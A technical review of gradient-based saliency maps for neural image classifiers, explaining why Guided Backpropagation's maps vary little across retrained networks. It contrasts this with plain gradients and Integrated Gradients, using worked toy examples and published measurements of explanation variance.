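# Gradient masking and the reliability of low-variance gradient-based saliency explanations

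## Saliency maps, backward passes and what makes an explanation reliable

A saliency map gives each input feature of a neural network a score, meant to show how much that feature mattered to one of the network's outputs. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and researchers usually display the map as an image of the same size as the original, brightest where the scores are highest. Engineers use these maps to debug classifiers, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. But nobody has a list of the pixels a large network relied on, so researchers can't check a map against the correct answer.

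When there is no known correct explanation to compare a saliency map against, one alternative is to test whether the map is repeatable. This involves training the same network several times from different random starts, computing the map for one photograph each time, and checking how far the maps agree. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) gives the intuition that a correct explanation should have low uncertainty and a wrong one high uncertainty. But a picture computed without any network would pass this test perfectly, because retraining would not change it. An edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in an image, produces such a picture and needs neither a model nor training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared an edge detector's output with the maps of several common methods and found that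 some looked very similar, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

Agreement between retrained networks therefore supports a saliency map only if the networks would have disagreed on a wrong one. Guided Backpropagation is the obvious method to test, since Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* that its maps vary little. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers with ReLU units and may not apply to other networks.

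### The plain gradient

A unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below. It then applies the rectified linear function, ReLU$(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approached saliency through the easy case. If the score of class $c$ were a linear function of the image $I$, say $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would give the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image $I_0$, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivative

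$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

This derivative, computed without modification, is the plain gradient. A large value at a pixel means that a tiny change there moves the score a lot. For colour images, the gradient has three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. The maps they published were already averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

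They also turned the maps into object outlines and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where the method had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner had 29.9%, but the winning system was trained on marked object positions, while theirs was trained only on image labels. So the plain gradient carries information about where an object is. This doesn't show which pixels the network used, because a classifier may also rely on the background.

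Backpropagation computes the derivative by the chain rule, working from the output back to the pixels. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the backward signal by the weights. At a ReLU, it uses the input $z$ that the ReLU received in the forward pass. The backward signal $r$ passes through unchanged if $z$ was positive, because the ReLU's slope is one there, and becomes zero if $z$ was negative, because the slope is zero. The signal below the ReLU is therefore $r \cdot \mathbf{1}(z > 0)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise.

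### Two altered rules, and a worked example

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a deconvnet, which runs a network's operations in reverse, to visualize what activates a unit deep inside the network. Since ReLU makes all forward activations non-negative, they reasoned that a valid reconstruction of those activations should be non-negative too, so they passed the backward signal through a ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that this is the only real difference from computing a gradient. The deconvnet rule, $r \cdot \mathbf{1}(r > 0)$, keeps the backward signal $r$ where it is positive and sets it to zero elsewhere, regardless of whether the unit was active in the forward pass.

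Guided Backpropagation applies both conditions, $r \cdot \mathbf{1}(z > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(r > 0)$. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* because the deconvnet gave no sharp pictures for the higher layers of their network. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and the deconvnet relies on "switches" that record where that value was. Their network had no max-pooling layers, so it had no switches. The extra condition produced clean pictures, and it stops the signals of units that lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither the deconvnet nor their own rule computes a true gradient, only an "imputed" version. They justified the method by how sharp the pictures were, which is a reasonable standard for visualising a unit but a weak one for explaining a decision.

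A network small enough to work by hand shows how far the rules can diverge. It has two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, three hidden ReLU units and one output:

$$h_A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_B = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_C = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2),$$

$$y = 2h_A - 3h_B + h_C.$$

On the forward pass, the three sums are 3, 1 and −1, so units A and B are on and C is off. The output is $y = 6 - 3 + 0 = 3$. On the backward pass, each hidden unit receives its output weight as the signal.

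| Hidden unit | Sum before ReLU ($z$) | Signal from above ($r$) | Passed by chain rule | Passed by deconvnet rule | Passed by guided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Map ($x_1$, $x_2$)** | | | **(−1, 5)** | **(1, 3)** | **(2, 2)** |

Each entry in the last row is the sum of the surviving signals, each multiplied by the weight connecting its unit to that input. Under the chain rule, $x_1$ gets $2 \cdot 1 + (-3) \cdot 1 = -1$ and $x_2$ gets $2 \cdot 1 + (-3) \cdot (-1) = 5$. The deconvnet rule drops B's signal and keeps C's, even though C was off, so $x_1$ gets $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 1$ and $x_2$ gets $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$. The guided rule keeps only A's signal, so both inputs get 2.

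Only the chain rule's values correctly predict how the network's output changes. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output by 0.1, to $2 \cdot 3.1 - 3 \cdot 1.1 = 2.9$, as the gradient of −1 implies. Someone who read the guided map as a slope would expect a rise of 0.2 and conclude that the two inputs matter equally.

Suppose a second training run gave unit B a weight of −5 instead of −3. The plain gradient becomes (−3, 7), but the guided map is still (2, 2), because the guided rule sets B's signal to zero whatever its size. The two networks therefore have identical guided maps even though they respond differently to the same change of input. An example with three hidden units proves nothing about a trained classifier, but it shows that a map can be stable for a reason unrelated to whether it is correct.

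Published descriptions of these rules conflict, so it is safer to rely on the formulas. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the rules correctly: ordinary backpropagation uses the forward activations to decide what to zero, the deconvnet uses the values being passed backward, and Guided Backpropagation uses both. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wrote that deconvnets too pass a signal only through units that were active in the forward pass, which conflicts with the formula in Simonyan and colleagues and with Zeiler and Fergus's own account. The online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the correct deconvnet formula and a numerical example that follows it, but the text between them describes a condition on the forward activations.

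### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Even a true gradient can be misleading as an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so it assigns no importance to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input and produced the whole change in the output.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, for images usually a black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

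$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

For the flat example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the score is $2 \cdot ½ = 1$. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the three-unit network with baseline (0, 0), the same units stay on along the whole path, so the gradient is constant. The scores are $2 \cdot (-1) = -2$ and $1 \cdot 5 = 5$, which sum to the output, 3. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations.

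Unlike the deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients uses the network's real derivatives throughout. It is less certain that it is the uniquely correct method of its kind. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and presents other sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

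*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME perturbs the input many times (for an image, by greying out patches) and records the model's output for each perturbed copy. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the saliency scores.

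### Getting many maps of one input

To measure how much a saliency map varies, a researcher needs several networks that the same training procedure could have produced. A deep ensemble provides these directly. The researcher trains copies of one architecture on the same data, each from a different random start, and computes a map with each copy.

Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and normally all units are on once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, the researcher leaves dropout active after training, so each pass through the one trained network uses a different random subset of units and yields a slightly different map. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye set the dropout probability to one half.

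Either way the result is a set of maps $E_1, \dots, E_T$ for a single input, from which one computes a mean and a spread at every pixel:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t E_t, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (E_t - \mu)^2.$$

Ensembles and dropout measure different things, though papers often report them side by side. Ensemble members are trained separately and share no weights, while dropout passes use the same trained network with some units turned off. Saliency maps that agree closely across dropout passes may still differ from the map a separately trained network would give.

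### Stability and faithfulness

Explanation variance is how much the map for one input differs between retrained networks, or between random passes through one network. Below, "stability" without qualification means that this variance is low. It does not refer to how the map of a fixed network responds to small changes in the input. *Saliency Maps* reports a 2019 experiment by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou in which small, deliberately chosen perturbations of the input shifted the highlighted pixels without changing the prediction.

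Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network's output depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful. They instead required local fidelity, which means that the explanation has to match how the model behaves near the input being explained.

Even locally, "depends on" can mean more than one thing. In the flat example at $x = 2$, the plain gradient gives 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at the current input, while Integrated Gradients measures the effect of the whole change from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions are meaningful only relative to such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median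 rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different quantities. It is harder to defend Guided Backpropagation this way, because its scores are neither slopes nor shares of a difference, and it is not obvious what quantity they estimate.

Neither stability nor faithfulness guarantees the other. The edge detector is perfectly stable but provides no information about the classifier. The plain gradients of the two toy networks, (−1, 5) and (−3, 7), differ, yet each exactly describes the local behaviour of its own network. High variance may therefore accurately reflect differences between the networks.

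### Two meanings of "masking"

Springenberg and colleagues used the phrase "masking out" to describe how their rule sets some backward signals to zero, and the 2016 taxonomy uses the same words. This masking is part of the explanation method, not the network. In the three-unit example, the network's gradient was perfectly informative, but the guided rule removed unit B's signal during the backward pass.

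Gradient masking here means that a network's true gradients carry little information about how its output responds to real changes in the input. The flat function at $x = 2$ is a small example, where an unaltered backward pass correctly returns zero even though moving $x$ back to 0 would remove the entire output. The term is not used below for the zeroing of signals by a backward rule. The distinction matters for diagnosis because restoring the chain rule reverses the guided rule's effect on unit B but does not help when the network's own gradients are flat.

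## Why plain gradients differ between networks that predict equally well

Two image classifiers with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can have very different plain gradients for the same photograph. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured this difference in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. Each copy started from different random weights, and all 30 reached between 87.4 and 89.1% validation accuracy. The researchers then computed the gradient of the raw class score for every validation image in every network. They used raw scores instead of final probabilities because the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 0 or 1.

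To summarise the spread, they divided the size of the mean map by the size of the standard deviation:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. This signal-to-noise ratio is 1 when the part that the networks have in common is as large as the typical departure of one network from it. For ResNet18 on Imagenette the average was 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. Across three architectures and two datasets (the other was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs), the averages ran from 0.44 to 0.59.

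These ratios translate into a similarity between two maps. Write each network's map as $\mu$ plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent, two maps have an expected inner product of $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, while each has an expected squared length of $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for unrelated ones, is then roughly

$$\frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2}.$$

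At 0.59 this gives about 0.26, which is low but still higher than the ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$ that 30 unrelated maps would have.

The ratio was unrelated to how well the networks classified an image, so a good prediction doesn't imply a repeatable map. In one image of a golf ball, a single network's gradient highlighted an area that barely overlapped with the mean map. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand for their variability, so the averages better show what is typical.

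### Does the training procedure explain it?

Woerl and colleagues had used a fast training schedule, which might itself have produced the noise, so they trained another 30 networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches of images. These networks were slightly less accurate. The ratio was 0.79, still below 1 but a third higher than the original, although they call the two results similar.

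A further experiment separated the effect of the random starting weights from that of the random order of training batches. Networks with different starting weights had a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.694, and networks with the same starting weights had a ratio of 0.830. Batch order and the other random choices in training are therefore enough to make the noise larger than the signal. The exact gap between the two ratios is somewhat uncertain, because 0.694 is well above the 0.59 found in the main experiment. Replacing batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, with another kind of normalisation barely changed the ratio (0.694 against 0.702).

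The dataset seems to matter more. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 200 networks on each of two image datasets and compared gradients between networks that differed only in their random seed. As a baseline, they compared gradients for different images in the same network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, two networks' gradients for the same image had a structural similarity of 0.25, against 0.50 for one network's gradients for two different images. On microscope images of colon tissue, the figures were 0.82 and 0.18. Accuracy was around 92% on both datasets, so networks with high accuracy can have either similar or dissimilar gradients.

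The effect also occurs outside image data. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that gradient-based explanations changed with the seed on a sentiment dataset and a diabetes dataset. Black and colleagues found that networks trained to predict credit risk on the German Credit dataset shared on average just over one of their five most important features.

### Methods that go beyond the plain gradient

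Woerl and colleagues repeated the measurement with several methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME, SmoothGrad, SHAP, DeepLIFT and GradCAM. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, in this case Integrated Gradients maps. SHAP scores a feature by the average effect of adding it to different combinations of other features. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. GradCAM uses gradients at an internal layer, so its maps are coarser than the image.

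| Signal-to-noise ratio | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | Imagenette, VGG19 | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
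| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| GradCAM, intermediate layer | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| GradCAM, top layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Only GradCAM exceeded 1. Most other methods improved somewhat on the plain gradient, but SHAP did worse everywhere, despite its strong theoretical justification. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that closely captures the features of one particular model may show the influence of that model's initialisation more clearly. To save computation, they ran Integrated Gradients on a tenth of the validation images and SmoothGrad and LIME on only 50, so small differences between those rows mean little.

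In its usual form, GradCAM sets negative scores to zero, which raises the ratio even when there is no signal. Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a ratio of 0. Setting its negative values to zero changes the mean to 0.40 and the standard deviation to 0.58, giving a ratio of 0.68, which is higher than that of any plain gradient in the table. GradCAM's best ratios are far above 0.68, so this clipping can't explain all of its advantage.

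### Why training leaves the slopes free

The training loss depends on a network's outputs on the training images and doesn't directly constrain its slopes there, so two functions can have nearly equal outputs but very different slopes. For example, if the training data lie at the whole numbers, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20\pi x)$ agree exactly on the data and differ by at most 0.1 elsewhere. At every data point, however, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is $1 + 2\pi$, or about 7.3.

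Black and colleagues proved a stronger result for the predicted labels. For any two-class classifier and any unrelated function, another classifier exists that predicts the same label at every input but has the unrelated function's gradient everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary. The function need only be bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. The proof adds a constant to this function where the label is positive and subtracts it where the label is negative, which sets the sign of the output without changing the gradient. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, so the measurements on trained networks are also needed.

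Ordinary training can leave a random component in the gradient when the training data occupy only some of the directions in the input space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied this case in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Gradient descent changes a first-layer unit's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If no training input extends in some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random initial values.

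Those leftover weights still contribute to the plain gradient. With $d$ input dimensions, $\ell$ of them unused by the data, and $k$ of the $m$ hidden units active, Melamed and colleagues proved that the part of the gradient in the unused directions has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with high probability. If half the units are active and half the directions unused, this is about 0.35. Since the leftover weights come from the random start, two networks with different starts will have unrelated gradients in these directions. Smaller initial weights, or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights, reduce the effect.

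The proof covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. Real images don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, but they come fairly close. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and a suitably chosen 216-dimensional subspace holds 95% of their variance.

### ReLU patterns and shattered gradients

A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. Within such a region the gradient is a product of matrices,

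$$W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where each $W$ holds a layer's weights and each $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for every active unit and a zero for every inactive one. When a unit switches on or off, one entry of a $D$ changes and the gradient jumps, although the output itself doesn't. In the three-unit network above, the gradient at (2, 1) is (−1, 5). At (1, 2), unit B is off and unit C is on, and the gradient is (1, 3).

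Depth multiplies the number of these regions. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed how quickly gradients at different inputs become unrelated as layers are added to a network with random initial weights. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, where each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that half the units in a layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Each extra layer then halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common, so the correlation between their gradients is $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers, or about 0.001 after ten.

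They illustrated this with networks that take one number and return one number, with 200 ReLU units per layer, at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from input to input, like a random walk. With 24 layers it resembled white noise, and the slopes at neighbouring inputs were almost uncorrelated. Residual networks such as ResNet18 add a layer's input to its output, and with batch normalisation the correlation falls much more slowly with depth, as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same difference.

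Shattering concerns the gradients of different inputs in one untrained network, so it doesn't directly account for explanation variance, which compares the gradients of one input in two trained networks. The two are probably connected because separate training runs put the boundaries between linear regions in slightly different places. If neighbouring regions have unrelated slopes, a small shift in a boundary can give the same input an unrelated gradient. But Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, and their analysis doesn't establish how much of it remains.

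Woerl and colleagues' measurements on trained networks support part of this account. They trained 20 small networks on Fashion-MNIST for each combination of depth (one to four convolutional layers) and width (4 to 128 filters). More depth consistently lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. More width raised it, roughly with the square root of the number of filters, as expected if many paths average out. Adding ReLU units or max-pooling caused the largest drop. Simple linear models had the best ratios. Their training problem is convex, so different runs cannot get stuck in inferior local minima.

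Shattering explains the comparison between large networks less well. VGG19 has no skip connections, so shattering should make its gradients much noisier than those of ResNet18. They were noisier on CIFAR-10 (0.436 against 0.555), but the two networks were almost equal on Imagenette (0.585 against 0.589). For Imagenette, Woerl and colleagues had replaced VGG19's ReLU units with a smooth alternative, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skip connections. It does indicate that the noise doesn't depend on the sharp corner in the ReLU function. Shattering is probably one of several causes.

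### Coral samples and random feature lists

*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026) describes an extreme case from biology. Victor trained networks to recognise heat stress in corals from 13 samples, each with 90,579 measurements of genes, proteins, metabolites and microbes. After 20 training steps, the training procedure scored every measurement by the size of its gradient and kept the top 1,300. Victor then checked whether different seeds selected the same measurements, using a stability index that is 0 for random selection and 1 for identical sets.

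Across seeds, the index was between 0.00 and 0.06. A t-test, which ranks measurements by how clearly they separate stressed from unstressed samples, necessarily had an index of 1.00 because it uses no random seed. Keeping the network's initial weights and changing the training samples raised the index to between 0.13 and 0.30, so the selection depended more on the random start than on which corals were used for training. A list of heat-stress markers chosen this way would therefore mostly reflect the seed. Classifiers trained on randomly chosen measurements also did about as well as those trained on the gradient's selection.

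The networks' weights had barely changed from their initial values, since the learning rate was low and training lasted only 20 steps. The gradients were also taken of an internal representation rather than a class score. The figures therefore show how bad the results can be with very little data and training, and don't carry over to a well-trained image classifier. The paper corrects its earlier versions, whose main claims Victor withdrew after finding an error in how the models were evaluated.

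### When correct explanations should differ

Maps can vary this much and still be correct, just as the two versions of the three-unit network had different but correct gradients. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different, equally good models for the same data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this literature, notes that such models often produce conflicting feature scores.

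Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data, $x_1 = x_2$. One network computes $y = x_1$, and another computes $y = x_2$. They make identical predictions on all the data, but the correct explanations are (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, as changing one input alone would show. A method that returned (½, ½) for both would be perfectly stable across the two networks but wrong about each.

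More generally, let $G$ be the correct score of one pixel, which varies from network to network, and let $E$ be the score that a method assigns. By the triangle inequality for standard deviations,

$$\text{sd}(E - G) \geq \text{sd}(G) - \text{sd}(E).$$

If a method's explanations vary less across networks than the correct explanations do, some of its explanations must be wrong. Low variance is therefore a good sign only when the correct explanations are similar.

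Whether the variation is a nuisance depends on what the saliency map is for. Woerl and colleagues call it noise because they want to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. A network's random initialization is irrelevant to that question, and averaging over many networks reduces its influence. But someone auditing a single deployed classifier wants to know what that classifier depends on, including any quirks caused by its random seed. Woerl and colleagues accept that attributions can differ between networks without being wrong, but add that some must be incomplete.

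Two networks can also have different gradients while relying on the same evidence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks that predict the same class for the same input, and takes low agreement between their feature scores as a sign that they rely on different evidence. This inference is weak for plain gradients. The functions $f$ and $g$ above have very different slopes but respond almost identically to any change in $x$ much larger than 0.1. Woerl and colleagues viewed the maps of many networks in succession and had the impression that the networks focused on different features of the object and that the amount of background noise also varied. They didn't measure how much each contributed to the differences between maps.

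Agreement also depends on how detailed the comparison is. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, retrained networks that plan delivery routes and found that their gradients ranked the same stop as most important only about half the time. The gradients matched on the most important type of constraint, such as vehicle capacity or time windows, in 63 to 99% of cases. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because there were only four types.

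How much the correct explanations vary between networks therefore depends on the size of the change to the image. For very small changes, the plain gradients are the correct explanations, and for ResNet18 on Imagenette, their standard deviation across 30 networks was 1.7 times their mean. Any map of these gradients that hardly varied across the networks would be badly wrong for many of them. For larger changes, such as covering part of an object, the networks may be much more alike, but testing this requires altering the images and recording how each network responds.

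## How Guided Backpropagation came out as the low-variance method

In a 2024 preprint, presented at a computer vision workshop in 2025, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro compared Guided Backpropagation with Integrated Gradients and LIME, and concluded that Guided Backpropagation's maps had low uncertainty. This is surprising if plain gradients differ between networks more than they agree, because Guided Backpropagation uses the same networks and changes only one rule of the backward pass.

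Other researchers had already estimated the uncertainty of saliency maps. Wickstrøm and colleagues combined Monte Carlo dropout with Guided Backpropagation. Slack and colleagues used a Bayesian framework to estimate the uncertainty of LIME and of a version of SHAP. Zhang and colleagues looked for the sources of LIME's variation, including the random choice of perturbed copies of the input.

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each. Drawing several sets of weights gives several networks, so the same input gets several maps. The paper computes these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back to the input by a fixed rule at each layer. The 2021 version of the paper gives the example of a tissue slide cut into small patches,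 which a network classifies as cancerous or not. An ordinary network returns one score per patch. A Bayesian network also gives a variance, which shows which patches the model is more certain about.

### The pipeline

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro test such combinations systematically. They train a network with a method that yields many predictions for one input, compute a saliency map for each prediction, and summarise the maps pixel by pixel.

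They used four training methods: the deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, Monte Carlo DropConnect and Flipout. Monte Carlo DropConnect resembles dropout but sets randomly chosen weights to zero on each pass instead of switching off whole units. Flipout learns a Gaussian distribution over the weights and draws new weights for each pass. Its training loss is lower for distributions that fit the labels and stay close to a distribution chosen beforehand.

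The summary consists of the mean $E_\mu$ and standard deviation $E_\sigma$ of the maps at each pixel, and their ratio, the coefficient of variation:

$$CV = \frac{E_\sigma}{E_\mu}.$$

A value of 0.1 means that a pixel's score typically differs from its average by a tenth of that average. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro proposed this ratio to combine an explanation and its uncertainty in one picture.

The three-unit network from the opening section can serve as a miniature ensemble. Its two versions differ only in unit B's output weight, which is −3 in one and −5 in the other. At the input (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) for Integrated Gradients, the pipeline gives:

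| Method | Map, version 1 | Map, version 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (−1, 5) | (−3, 7) | (−2, 6) | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.17) |
| Integrated Gradients | (−2, 5) | (−6, 7) | (−4, 6) | (2, 1) | (−0.5, 0.17) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Guided Backpropagation has no variance at all here, although its map gives the wrong slopes for both networks.

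The real experiments used two image datasets: CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and FER+, which has pictures of faces in eight classes of expression. The classifier was a small VGG-style network with three blocks, each containing a convolution, batch normalisation and max-pooling, followed by two fully connected layers. A third dataset, California Housing, was used to test the pipeline on a table of numbers. For this dataset, a network with four fully connected layers predicted house prices from eight features, such as location, the age of the houses and median income.

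The three explanation methods were never all compared on the same data. Guided Backpropagation was compared only with Integrated Gradients on the images, because LIME was too slow to run on them, and only with LIME on the housing data.

### What the maps showed

For a photograph of a truck from CIFAR-10, the mean map from Guided Backpropagation was bright on the parts that Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro considered relevant. The standard deviation map from Guided Backpropagation was darker than the one from Integrated Gradients. For a surprised face from FER+, Guided Backpropagation showed the facial features more clearly than Integrated Gradients, whose mean map was scattered over the image. The coefficient of variation for Guided Backpropagation was low around these features under all four training methods.

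For the housing data, they plotted one example's scores as bars. LIME's average scores were generally smaller than Guided Backpropagation's, and they took this as a sign that the individual LIME explanations agreed less. But the two methods score features on different scales, so a smaller average doesn't imply less agreement. Halving every LIME score would halve the average without changing how well the explanations agree.

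The coefficients of variation are better evidence. LIME's were slightly higher for several features, especially with deep ensembles and DropConnect. Guided Backpropagation's were also higher for a couple of features, but to a smaller degree and mostly with deep ensembles. However, LIME draws new randomly altered copies of the input each time it runs, which Guided Backpropagation does not. LIME can therefore give two different explanations for the same input even when the network's weights are fixed, so some of the difference between the methods may not come from the network.

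Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that any of the four training methods, combined with Guided Backpropagation, can produce "useful and highly confident" explanations. The evidence for "highly confident" is mostly example maps. The preprint shows maps for one image from each image dataset, and the workshop version adds six more examples. The preprint doesn't report a coefficient of variation averaged over a test set, so a reader can't tell how much lower the variance is with Guided Backpropagation or how often another method has lower variance. Its tables cover many images, but they report deletion and insertion scores, which track the class score as pixels are removed or restored rather than measuring variance.

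In those tables, with a deep ensemble and Guided Backpropagation, the score for trucks fell about as fast when the most variable pixels were removed first as when the pixels with the highest average saliency were removed first (deletion scores of 0.59 and 0.62). The most variable pixels therefore seem to matter to the classifier about as much as those with the highest average saliency. This is compatible with a low coefficient of variation, since the standard deviation may grow with the mean, but it fits less well with the idea that disagreement is confined to unimportant parts of the image.

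To call the explanations "useful", Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro reasoned further that features with a high mean and a low coefficient of variation are more likely to have influenced the output. But an edge detector would meet both conditions at every outline in the photograph. They also judged relevance by eye, and a person expects a truck classifier to rely on the truck, whether or not it does. They warn that both saliency maps and uncertainty estimates can mislead and always need additional validation. In a separate paper on randomisation tests, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye note that ensembles seem to pass with all three explanation methods, though they did not intend this as a definite verdict.

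The FER+ classifier was often wrong, so Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also computed maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one. The maps changed little, and those from Guided Backpropagation changed less than those from Integrated Gradients. The researchers suggest that most of the sampled predictions may have been correct, in which case both versions explain the same output. Alternatively, a guided map may depend only weakly on the class it is meant to explain. The slight change in the Integrated Gradients maps suggests that some of the predictions were wrong, but without a count of the wrong ones, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

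### Does Integrated Gradients accumulate noise?

In the preprint, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro propose no mechanism for the low variance of Guided Backpropagation, but they suggest why the Integrated Gradients maps looked noisier. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many steps between the baseline and the image, and this may accumulate activations that highlight irrelevant regions.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) independently supports this explanation of grainy maps. It identifies the accumulation of noise along the path as one cause of spurious scores in regions unrelated to the predicted class, and proposes a path that adapts to reduce the noise. Despite its name, the method is a variant of Integrated Gradients, not of Guided Backpropagation.

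A grainy map can still be stable. If every retrained network produced the same speckles in the same places, the map would look noisy but have no explanation variance. The accumulation account is about the speckles within one map, and explaining high variance would also require them to appear in different places in different networks.

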